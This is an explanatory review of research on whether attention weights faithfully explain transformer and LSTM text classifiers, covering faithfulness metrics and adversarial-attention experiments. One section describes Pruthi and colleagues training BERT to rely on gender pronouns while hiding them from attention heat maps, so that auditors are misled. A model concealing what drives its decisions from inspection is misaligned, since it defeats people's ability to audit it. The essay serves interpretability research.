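# Attention weights as explanations of transformer classifiers, and their combination with explanations from language models

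## What would it take for attention weights to explain a prediction?

A transformer classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens inside a layer. Each token has a value vector, and an attention weight between 0 and 1 sets how much of that value vector goes into another token's new vector.

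Software can print such weights over the text as a heat map, with darker words for larger weights. A reader who sees "dull" in dark red beside the label "negative" will probably conclude that the classifier chose the label because of "dull". Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Researchers have disputed this since 2019, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. The heat map explains the label only if the dark words actually produced it, which the arithmetic of attention does not guarantee.

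### From scores to a weighted average

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value vector. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every token's key. Each dot product is a score for how well the two match. The layer then turns the scores into weights and uses the weights to average the value vectors:

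$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d is the length of a key vector. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights for a position are all positive and sum to 1.

Suppose a position reads from the three tokens "dull", "film" and "the", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the output is

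$$0.665\,(1,0)+0.245\,(0,2)+0.090\,(3,1)=(0.935,\;0.580).$$

With d = 64, the raw dot products behind those scores were 16, 8 and 0. Without the division by √d, "dull" would take 0.9997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because long vectors tend to produce large dot products, which push the softmax into a region where the gradients used in training become extremely small.

The weights always add up to 1, so raising the score of "dull" alone would lower the weight of "film" even though the score of "film" stayed the same. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. The formula for the weights also doesn't include the label. A weight of 0.665 is one word's share of an average, which the rest of the network still has to turn into a prediction.

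### One attention layer, or 144 heads

How much of the network remains after the averaging depends on the architecture. The classifiers in the early experiments were mostly simple ones. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer assigns each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output layer receives only the weighted sum:

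$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat{y}=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here θ denotes the parameters of the output layer, and σ turns that layer's result into a prediction. The output layer receives information about the text only through that one average. Each word has one weight, so it is clear which weights to draw.

Even so, an attention weight applies to the model's state at a word, and Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that this state may already contain information from other inputs. In "not a good film", the state at "good" can carry the effect of "not", so a heat map that darkens "good" would not show that the negative signal came from "not".

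A transformer repeats the mixing many times. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. A residual connection then adds each token's old vector to the new mixture, and a feed-forward network transforms each position separately. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers of 12 heads in its base version and 24 layers of 16 heads in its large version. For classification, it places a special token, [CLS], before the text. The output layer takes only the final vector at [CLS] as input, and training on the labelled task adjusts all the network's parameters.

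This design is still in use. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, treats [CLS] classifiers as one of the main families of fast decision models. Roitman also describes a closely related design that scores a text from the last token's vector in a decoder, the kind of transformer that underlies text generators. In a decoder, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text.

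For a 20-token input, the base version of BERT computes 144 × 20 × 20 = 57,600 attention weights across its 144 heads. The rows for [CLS] alone contain 2,880, but a heat map of the input shows only one value per token, so someone has to choose a layer and decide what to do with its heads. The simplest choice is raw attention, which uses the weights as importance scores with no correction beyond averaging over heads. In the last layer, though, [CLS] draws on vectors that eleven earlier layers have already mixed. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes this as an entanglement problem, in which the weights grow more diffuse with depth and it becomes harder to trace a prediction back to particular input tokens.

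Evidence about attention in a single-layer classifier does not always apply to BERT, or the reverse. Replacing the attention weights in a single-layer classifier changes the whole route from the word states to the label. Replacing them in one BERT head leaves 143 other heads and all the residual connections in place, so an unchanged prediction is much weaker evidence about attention as a whole. Even if attention weights explain predictions well in the single-layer classifier, they may not do so in BERT's last layer. Jain and Wallace said their doubts applied to "at least" models with recurrent encoders.

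Much of the literature studies recurrent networks. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) tabulated the work that followed the first papers. Of the 22 studies that tested a model, 14 used a recurrent network and nine used a transformer, including five that used both. Bibal and colleagues also noted that few studies had looked at explanation with multiple heads.

Attention scores listed under "BERT" in a results table may not come from BERT's own attention heads. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) ran texts through BERT, placed an LSTM on top, and then added a separate attention layer. The attention scores they report come from that added layer.

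### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

A heat map can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. For example, a review classifier may learn to predict "negative" from a website's name because most of the negative reviews in its training data came from that site. If a review contains both that name and the word "dull", a heat map that darkens "dull" is plausible but unfaithful. A map that darkens the site's name looks like a mistake, but it is faithful, and developers need to see it.

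Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more extreme case, a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who work with this system make better decisions because the sensible-looking maps accompany correct answers, but the maps contain no information about how the model reached those answers. Neither success with users nor human approval is therefore evidence of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement and human-provided correct answers kept out of faithfulness tests altogether. An explanation method also has to work for wrong predictions, where a good explanation may look absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a mechanism because it is supposedly interpretable by design, and attention is one of their examples.

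Nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare with the heat map, so every test relies on a substitute that rests on an assumption. Heat maps assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Language often breaks the independence assumption, as in "not good". An explanation is also an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for grading faithfulness by model, task and type of input rather than judging an explanation faithful or unfaithful. That seems the right standard for attention weights, which need not be perfect but should be reliable enough for a stated classifier and use.

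### Deleting the highlighted words

The most common substitute is a deletion test, which removes or keeps only the highlighted input and measures how the prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard versions. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j for the text x, and let r be the highlighted tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

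$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted tokens. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence when its evidence disappears. It should have low sufficiency, because the evidence alone should nearly reproduce the original prediction. (The name is awkward, since a low number means that the highlight is sufficient.)

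Take the review "a dull, tedious film" and a classifier that gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. The numbers below are invented.

| Highlighted | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, tedious | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| dull | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Highlighting both adjectives passes both tests, while highlighting "film" fails both. "Dull" alone is nearly sufficient, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.05 because "tedious" remains and supports the same prediction. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the model didn't use the word or that other words in the text provide the same evidence.

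Attention gives every token a score, so the tester also has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues either took as many top-scoring tokens as human annotators had marked on average in that dataset, or averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They ran the same tests on random scores for comparison. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles about clinical trials, their attention scores matched human-marked passages far better than random scores did, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.506 against 0.014. But comprehensiveness was almost the same for both, at −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random scores, so by these measures the highlights were plausible but not faithful. However, the classifier performed poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 1) of 0.429. On film reviews, where the classifier reached 0.970, attention beat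 random scores on comprehensiveness, by 0.129 to 0.058.

Deleting words may leave a text unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova note that the probability can fall for that reason rather than because an important word is gone. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that deletion can remove useful context and may capture only one kind of dependence between the highlight and the prediction. Sun treats the two tests as specific diagnostics to read alongside other properties of an explanation, and it is sensible to treat any single score for attention the same way.

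### The competing methods

Several standard alternatives to attention were designed to produce a feature attribution, which is a score for each input token's importance to a prediction.

Leave-one-out deletes one token at a time and records the change in the output. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's input vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates what the token contributed to this prediction. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as all-zero vectors, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. It uses the whole path because the gradient at the input alone can fall close to zero in a well-trained model. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text, fits a simple model to the results, and uses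 that model's coefficients as the scores.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, treat tokens as players in a team and average the change each token makes when it joins every possible subset of the others. In the example above, leave-one-out gives "dull" a score of 0.05. Suppose deleting "tedious" alone also leaves a probability of 0.90, and count only the two adjectives as players. The Shapley value of "dull" is then the average of 0.45 (its effect when "tedious" is absent) and 0.05 (its effect when "tedious" is present), which is 0.25. "Tedious" has the same value, so together they account for the full drop of 0.50. Because 20 tokens have more than a million subsets, practical versions use a sample to reduce computation.

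Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to know which words mattered most should use methods of this kind. These methods typically cover the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along it. Attention takes less computation because it needs only a forward pass, but many of the alternatives add just one backward pass. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, see more value in the weights. They accept that attention does not directly determine the output, but argue that an explanation of a transformer should use its central mechanism, and they combine the weights with gradients and Shapley values. Attention on its own is harder to justify, because it has to match methods that need only slightly more computation. Those methods have faults too,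 however, and a disagreement between attention and gradients is not enough to tell which of them is wrong.

### Adding a written explanation

All these methods produce a list of scores, which doesn't show how the words relate to one another. A language model can describe those relations in a free-text account of why a prediction was made, possibly using information from outside the input. But a fluent account may not describe how the classifier made the prediction, particularly when a different model writes it. Jacovi and Goldberg already made this point about text generators trained on human explanations, which learn to be plausible with no guarantee of faithfulness. Combining the two approaches is appealing because signals from inside the classifier could tie the text to the actual computation, and the text could make those signals readable. Sun describes highlights as a bridge of this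 kind between model behaviour and written explanations. If a written explanation relies on attention weights, it can be no more faithful to the classifier than those weights are, unless other evidence corrects them.

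## What did the first experiments on attention as explanation show?

In 2019, Jain and Wallace examined whether the words with the largest attention weights are responsible for a prediction. They knew of no earlier formal test. They reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. Later papers call these two conditions consistency and exclusivity.

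Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on seven datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets that may mention a drug's side effects, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), business or world news (AG News), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries. The classifier had to recognise diabetes in one set of summaries and tell chronic from acute anaemia in the other. They also used four question-answering tasks and SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The average length of the classification texts ranged from 19 tokens in SST to 2,188 in the anaemia summaries.

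They also trained an averaging encoder to compare with their BiLSTM. It passes each word's vector through a small layer separately, so each word's state contains no information about the other words.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

For each text, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with leave-one-out scores and with gradients calculated while holding the attention weights fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. A τ of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of the pairs.

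The table gives the average τ for texts in each of the two predicted classes.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Drug tweets | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
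| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's attention agreed with the gradients hardly more often than chance. With the averaging encoder, the rank correlation (τ) between attention and gradients was between 0.65 and 0.81 on every classification dataset.

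Jain and Wallace admitted that how high τ should be is a matter of opinion, and they did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. Unimportant words can lower τ, because their order is arbitrary and a long text has many of them. But the same noise should have weakened the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and their τ with each other was on average more than 0.2 higher than attention's τ with either. The noise should also have lowered τ for the averaging encoder.

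The BiLSTM's mixing of words is the more likely cause, since the averaging encoder doesn't mix them. Transformers also mix tokens, so the averaging encoder's good results don't apply to BERT. The BiLSTM's poor results may not apply either, because transformers mix tokens differently and have residual connections.

### Erasing the states with the most attention

Even if mixing means that a state no longer represents a single word, attention might still rank the states correctly. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this weaker claim by setting chosen attention weights to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1, and rerunning the output layer to see whether the predicted class changed. They used Yahoo Answers questions, classified into ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, classified into five or ten ratings. One of their main models uses attention first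 to combine words into sentence vectors and then to combine the sentence vectors, and they tested the second step.

Erasing the sentence with the most attention changed the classifier's decision more often than erasing a random sentence. In 12.2% of the IMDB reviews, the decision changed only when the top sentence was erased, compared with 1.4% where it changed only when the random one was. But erasing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in about 86% of IMDB reviews and about 90% of the texts in the other three datasets. Serrano and Smith partly attributed this to repetition, since several sentences in a question about sport, for example, may each be enough to identify the topic. They still found it surprising because the model usually weighs ten sentences or fewer.

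They then erased states from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. Ranking the states by attention usually took fewer erasures than a random order, but it took more than ranking them by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The comparison slightly favours gradients, because they are computed from the output that has to change. But a heat map is supposed to show the states behind the decision, and the gradient ranking identified those states better.

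Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large share of the states to change a decision when a recurrent network had mixed the whole text word by word. They had to erase far fewer when the encoder mixed only two neighbours on either side, and fewest when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging encoder, and it makes mixing a more convincing explanation of attention's weaker results than a defect in attention itself. Serrano and Smith did not test multiple heads, self-attention or any layer but the last, so their results are not direct evidence about BERT.

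### Different weights, same prediction

To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace kept the BiLSTM's states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was close to zero, even though one word had held a large weight. In one negative film review, the heat map emphasised "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

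Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. The output layer turns each state into a push on the score, and attention averages the pushes. Suppose three states push the score by 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The score and the probability are then

$$0.665(2.0)+0.245(2.1)+0.090(1.9)=2.016,\qquad \sigma(2.016)=0.882.$$

Reversing the weights gives

$$0.090(2.0)+0.245(2.1)+0.665(1.9)=1.958,\qquad \sigma(1.958)=0.876.$$

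If the pushes had been 3, 0 and −3, the same reversal would have moved the probability from 0.849 to 0.151. An unchanged prediction therefore means that the states were nearly interchangeable for the output layer, not that the attention layer assigned its weights at random.

Hidden states in real LSTMs are rather similar. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in a text, which is 1 if they all point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on this similarity, which reduced accuracy on IMDB only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights in these LSTMs did change the predictions.

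Mohankumar and colleagues also found that the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention on Yelp reviews to punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the tokens. They suspect that the state at a comma can hold a summary of the whole text. If so, a heat map that highlights a comma may accurately show where the model got its information but be useless to a reader who wants to know which words mattered.

Shuffling finds alternative weights only by luck, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. Their adversarial attention is a set of weights that differs as much as possible from the original and leaves the prediction almost unchanged. With $\hat\alpha$ for the original weights and $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$ for the alternatives, the search solves

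$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha]+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\hat y(x,\hat\alpha)]\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } i$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if the sets are identical and about 0.69 if no word has weight in both. The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original, and the second pushes them away from one another. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, this equals the absolute change in either probability. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In the example above, moving all the weight to the second word gives a probability of 0.891, which is within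 the limit, and a JSD of 0.38.

For many texts, the search found attention weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In one review, it shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. A large original weight made such alternatives only slightly harder to find.

Diabetes was the exception, because very different weights usually did change the prediction when the classifier had recognised the disease. Jain and Wallace think that a few words indicate diabetes almost by themselves. If only the states at those words push the classifier towards "diabetes", any weighted average that still gives that prediction has to give those words weight. Yet τ between attention and gradients was 0.38 for these predictions, no higher than on SST. A low τ over nearly two thousand tokens is evidently compatible with attention on the few words that matter.

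### Does a second heat map refute the first?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but rejected the conclusion from swapped weights, partly because of how Jain and Wallace chose the new weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose weights for each text separately, so they had not found a model that would produce those weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, similarly objected that nobody would rely on weights that the model doesn't produce.

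Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". In their view, attention provides *an* explanation, and finding a second one doesn't make the first false. They add that alternatives are easy to find, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and so 178 weights that can vary freely, while the output is a single number. Many combinations of weights will give the same number whatever the model is like.

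This argument is logically sound, since whether other weights would have given the same output is a separate question from whether these weights produced it. But the weights cannot always be changed freely. The diabetes texts had ten times as many tokens, yet the search for alternative weights still had trouble with the positive texts. A failed search is therefore informative. A successful search is harder to interpret because it can succeed for at least two reasons. In "a dull, tedious film", the weight can move from "dull" to "tedious" because each is a good reason for the label. It can also move from "waste" to "was" if the state at "was" already contains the effect of "waste". In the first case, the original heat map is incomplete. In the second, it is unreliable to infer which words mattered from the weights on their states.

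Saying that attention "explains" an answer can also mean either that it shows how much each word contributed to the score or that it shows which words made the difference to the answer. In the example with pushes of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the first word contributed 1.33 of the total score of 2.016, so its dark colour correctly shows its contribution. But the model would have given the same answer if it had emphasised either of the other words, and most people who look at a heat map want to know what made the difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection supports only the first claim. They partly concede this by accepting that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement if an explanation has to show how inputs lead to outputs, though they call the exclusivity argument invalid if an explanation only has to be plausible.

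Jain discussed this again in a joint talk with Wiegreffe, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. Swapping the attention weights can't show whether it does.

Recent papers differ over how much to conclude from the swapped weights. *In Transformer We Trust?* discusses transformers and treats the result as fundamentally undermining raw attention as a causal explanation, although Jain and Wallace tested no transformers. Two 2026 papers draw narrower conclusions, which fit the experiment better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes only that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* takes the result to show that an observed attention pattern may not be necessary,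 and gives this as a reason to intervene on heads rather than look at them.

### Four tests with whole models

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that keep the attention layer connected to the rest of the model. They used LSTM classifiers on six of Jain and Wallace's datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained each model with all the attention weights in a text fixed at the same value. If performance hardly suffers, the model didn't need attention. F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. They dropped the two news datasets as unsuitable for the debate and kept SST as a borderline case. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge attention as a mechanism. For someone using a heat map to understand a news classifier, however, the result is a reason to doubt the map, because the classifier didn't need the weights it shows.

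According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that attention over a single text acts much like a gate, so its weights don't explain the model's reasoning. Altering the learned weights made performance much worse in translation, in tasks with a second text and in self-attention networks, so transformers probably pass the uniform-weights test. Even if a transformer depends on its attention weights, a heat map of those in its last layer can still be misleading.

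The second test was to train the same model eight times with different random seeds. On SST the attention weights stayed surprisingly similar. For negative texts in Diabetes they varied widely, so the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace had found there were less remarkable than they looked. This variation can also count against attention as an explanation. If retraining the model gives much the same predictions but a different heat map, the map may describe one run of the model, but it isn't a dependable guide to the task.

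For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model with its own attention parameters. It had to reproduce the original model's predictions on every text while moving its attention weights away from the original ones. With a for the adversary and b for the base model, the loss for one text is

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

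KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also measures how much two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. After training, the adversary reached an F1 of 0.905 on IMDB, as good as the original model, with an average JSD of 0.615. On Diabetes, it kept its F1 of 0.775 at a JSD of 0.409, but at a JSD of 0.646 its F1 fell to 0.690, below that of the model with uniform weights. So a real model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, most easily where attention matters little. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that choosing weights separately for each text had considerably exaggerated how much the weights can change without affecting predictions.

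In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the attention weights are useful in another model. They trained a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours and averages the words using weights from another source. The table gives F1 scores for this model and the LSTM.

| Dataset | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
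|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights are clearly not arbitrary, since they contain information about which words are useful. The adversary's weights were much worse on every dataset except Anaemia.

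On Diabetes, the simple model scored 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.503 with the adversary's, but this gap is harder to interpret because the adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690. IMDB gives better evidence, because there the adversary predicted as well as the original. With the adversary's weights, the simple model still scored only 0.700, well below its score with uniform weights.

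But it is not obvious that this makes the adversary's heat map less faithful *to the adversary*. An LSTM can put its weight on "and" and still classify correctly, because its state at that word contains information from the rest of the sentence. If the LSTM relies on that state, a heat map that highlights "and" is faithful to it. The simple model receives only the word "and", so the test measures whether attention falls on words that are informative by themselves, which is a property of the words and the task.

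By 2023 the two sides had largely converged. Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both searches had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that the answer depends on the dataset and the model. They concluded that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. For BERT, they pointed to work by Pruthi and colleagues.

### Models trained to hide a word

Pruthi and colleagues asked what a dishonest developer could do. They chose words that a classifier was not supposed to use, such as "he" and "she", and trained it with an extra penalty for giving them attention:

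$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{\top}m)$$

Here m is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other, so $\alpha^{\top}m$ is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty is zero when this total is 0 and grows without limit as it approaches 1. The penalty only discourages attention to forbidden words, so the model can still use them.

Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. In one task, BERT had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, which they had labelled by the pronouns alone. Ordinary BERT was right every time and gave the pronouns 80.8% of the attention from [CLS], averaged over heads. When training penalised attention to the pronouns, BERT was right 99.9% of the time and gave them less than 0.001%. It must still have been using them, because its accuracy without access to the pronouns was only 72.8%. A version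 of the penalty applied to the head that attended most to the pronouns also worked, so inspecting each head separately would not have revealed their use. Pruthi and colleagues had also blocked attention between the penalised words and all other words in every layer, so BERT could not get the pronouns' information through neighbouring words.

They traced the workarounds in two smaller models. When they set the BiLSTM's remaining attention on pronouns to zero, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already carried the information to other words. A model with attention directly over word vectors had no such connections, and its accuracy dropped to about 50%. During training, that model had made the pronouns' vectors much longer. A weight of 0.001 on a vector of length 500 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1,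 so the pronouns still influenced the prediction even though the heat map showed almost no attention on them. The workarounds were less effective when the forbidden words were an entire film-review sentence and the permitted words came from Wikipedia. Both smaller models then lost much of their accuracy as their attention moved away from the review, but BERT stayed above 90%.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students heat maps from BiLSTMs that predicted whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had skewed the data so that gender helped predict the occupation. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When the attention was manipulated to hide the pronouns, they thought gender had influenced none, although the model was just as accurate and still used gender. They rated how well these maps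 captured the factors behind the predictions at 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention. Maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary scored 1.00 because they tended to put all the weight on one uninformative word.

Three students are a small sample, but the accuracy figures don't depend on them. Among the early experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that a transformer's attention weights can mislead. The objection about swapped weights doesn't apply, because the models produce these weights themselves. The experiment shows that a model can rely on a word while giving it almost no attention. It doesn't show how often this happens without a penalty in training, and Pruthi and colleagues called the value of ordinary attention an open question. Still, an auditor who didn't see how a classifier was trained can't rule out that it relies on gender just because a heat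 map shows no attention there.

### Information in the attended states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) reported a more favourable result in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. Like Serrano and Smith, they examined the states that enter the attention layer. They measured each state's mutual information with the output, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the prediction. If attention weights show which states matter most to the prediction, as a heat map suggests, the states with the largest weights should have the most mutual information.

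Estimating mutual information requires many examples, so Wen and colleagues pooled the test texts. They put the most heavily weighted state of every text in one group, the second most heavily weighted in another, and so on. They estimated the mutual information for each group and compared the groups' ranking by mutual information with their ranking by attention weight, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts disagreements near the top more heavily. They did this for three encoders and three ways of computing attention scores.

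The match depended strongly on how attention was scored. Additive attention, which passes the states through a small network and was the main type in Jain and Wallace's experiments, averaged 0.80. A deeper network averaged 0.74, and scaled dot-product attention only 0.45. A BiLSTM with additive attention reached 0.92. The match was poor where the weights were nearly equal, so there is little reason to trust small differences in shade on a heat map.

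These numbers don't contradict Jain and Wallace's τ of about 0.4, because the two studies measured different things. Jain and Wallace ranked the words within one text, and the heat map a user sees also covers one text. Wen and colleagues ranked groups of states across a whole test set, so a high τ means that heavily weighted states are the most informative on average, but not necessarily in a particular review. It also doesn't connect the states with the words, which Wen and colleagues name as the limit of their analysis.

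They also repeated the measurement on adversaries trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. They count this as robustness, but it can equally be a reason for caution, because two models with similar predictions and clearly different heat maps both passed. Each map may describe its own model correctly at the level of states. In that case, the test supports attention as an account of what one layer does, but someone who wants to know which words decided the label still cannot tell which map to use.

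Transformers use scaled dot-product attention, the type that did worst. This result is only weak evidence about transformers, because the version that Wen and colleagues tested on classification had a single learned query and one set of weights over the states, while BERT has many queries and many sets of weights.

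## Why can a heavily weighted token contribute little?

Pruthi and colleagues used a training penalty to make classifiers rely on a word while giving it almost no attention. Even ordinary transformers can give a word a large weight but little influence, or the reverse. A word's influence on the label also depends on its value vector, a residual connection, a feed-forward network and all the later layers, which a heat map of attention weights doesn't show.

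### Weights multiply vectors of different sizes

Suppose the output layer of a simple classifier takes the output of a single attention head as input. The head gives "the", "film" and "dull" weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output layer maps each token's value vector to a number, and the token's contribution to the score for "positive" is that number multiplied by its attention weight.

| Token | Attention weight | Push towards "positive" | Contribution |
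|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| film | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| dull | 0.090 | −6 | −0.54 |

The contributions add up to −0.35, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.41, so the classifier predicts "negative". If "dull" were removed and the other two weights were rescaled to sum to 1, the probability would be 0.55 and the label would be "positive". "Dull" therefore decides the label, even though it has the lowest attention weight and a heat map shows "the" with more than seven times that weight.

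Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT. They wrote the output of a head at position i as a sum with one term per token:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

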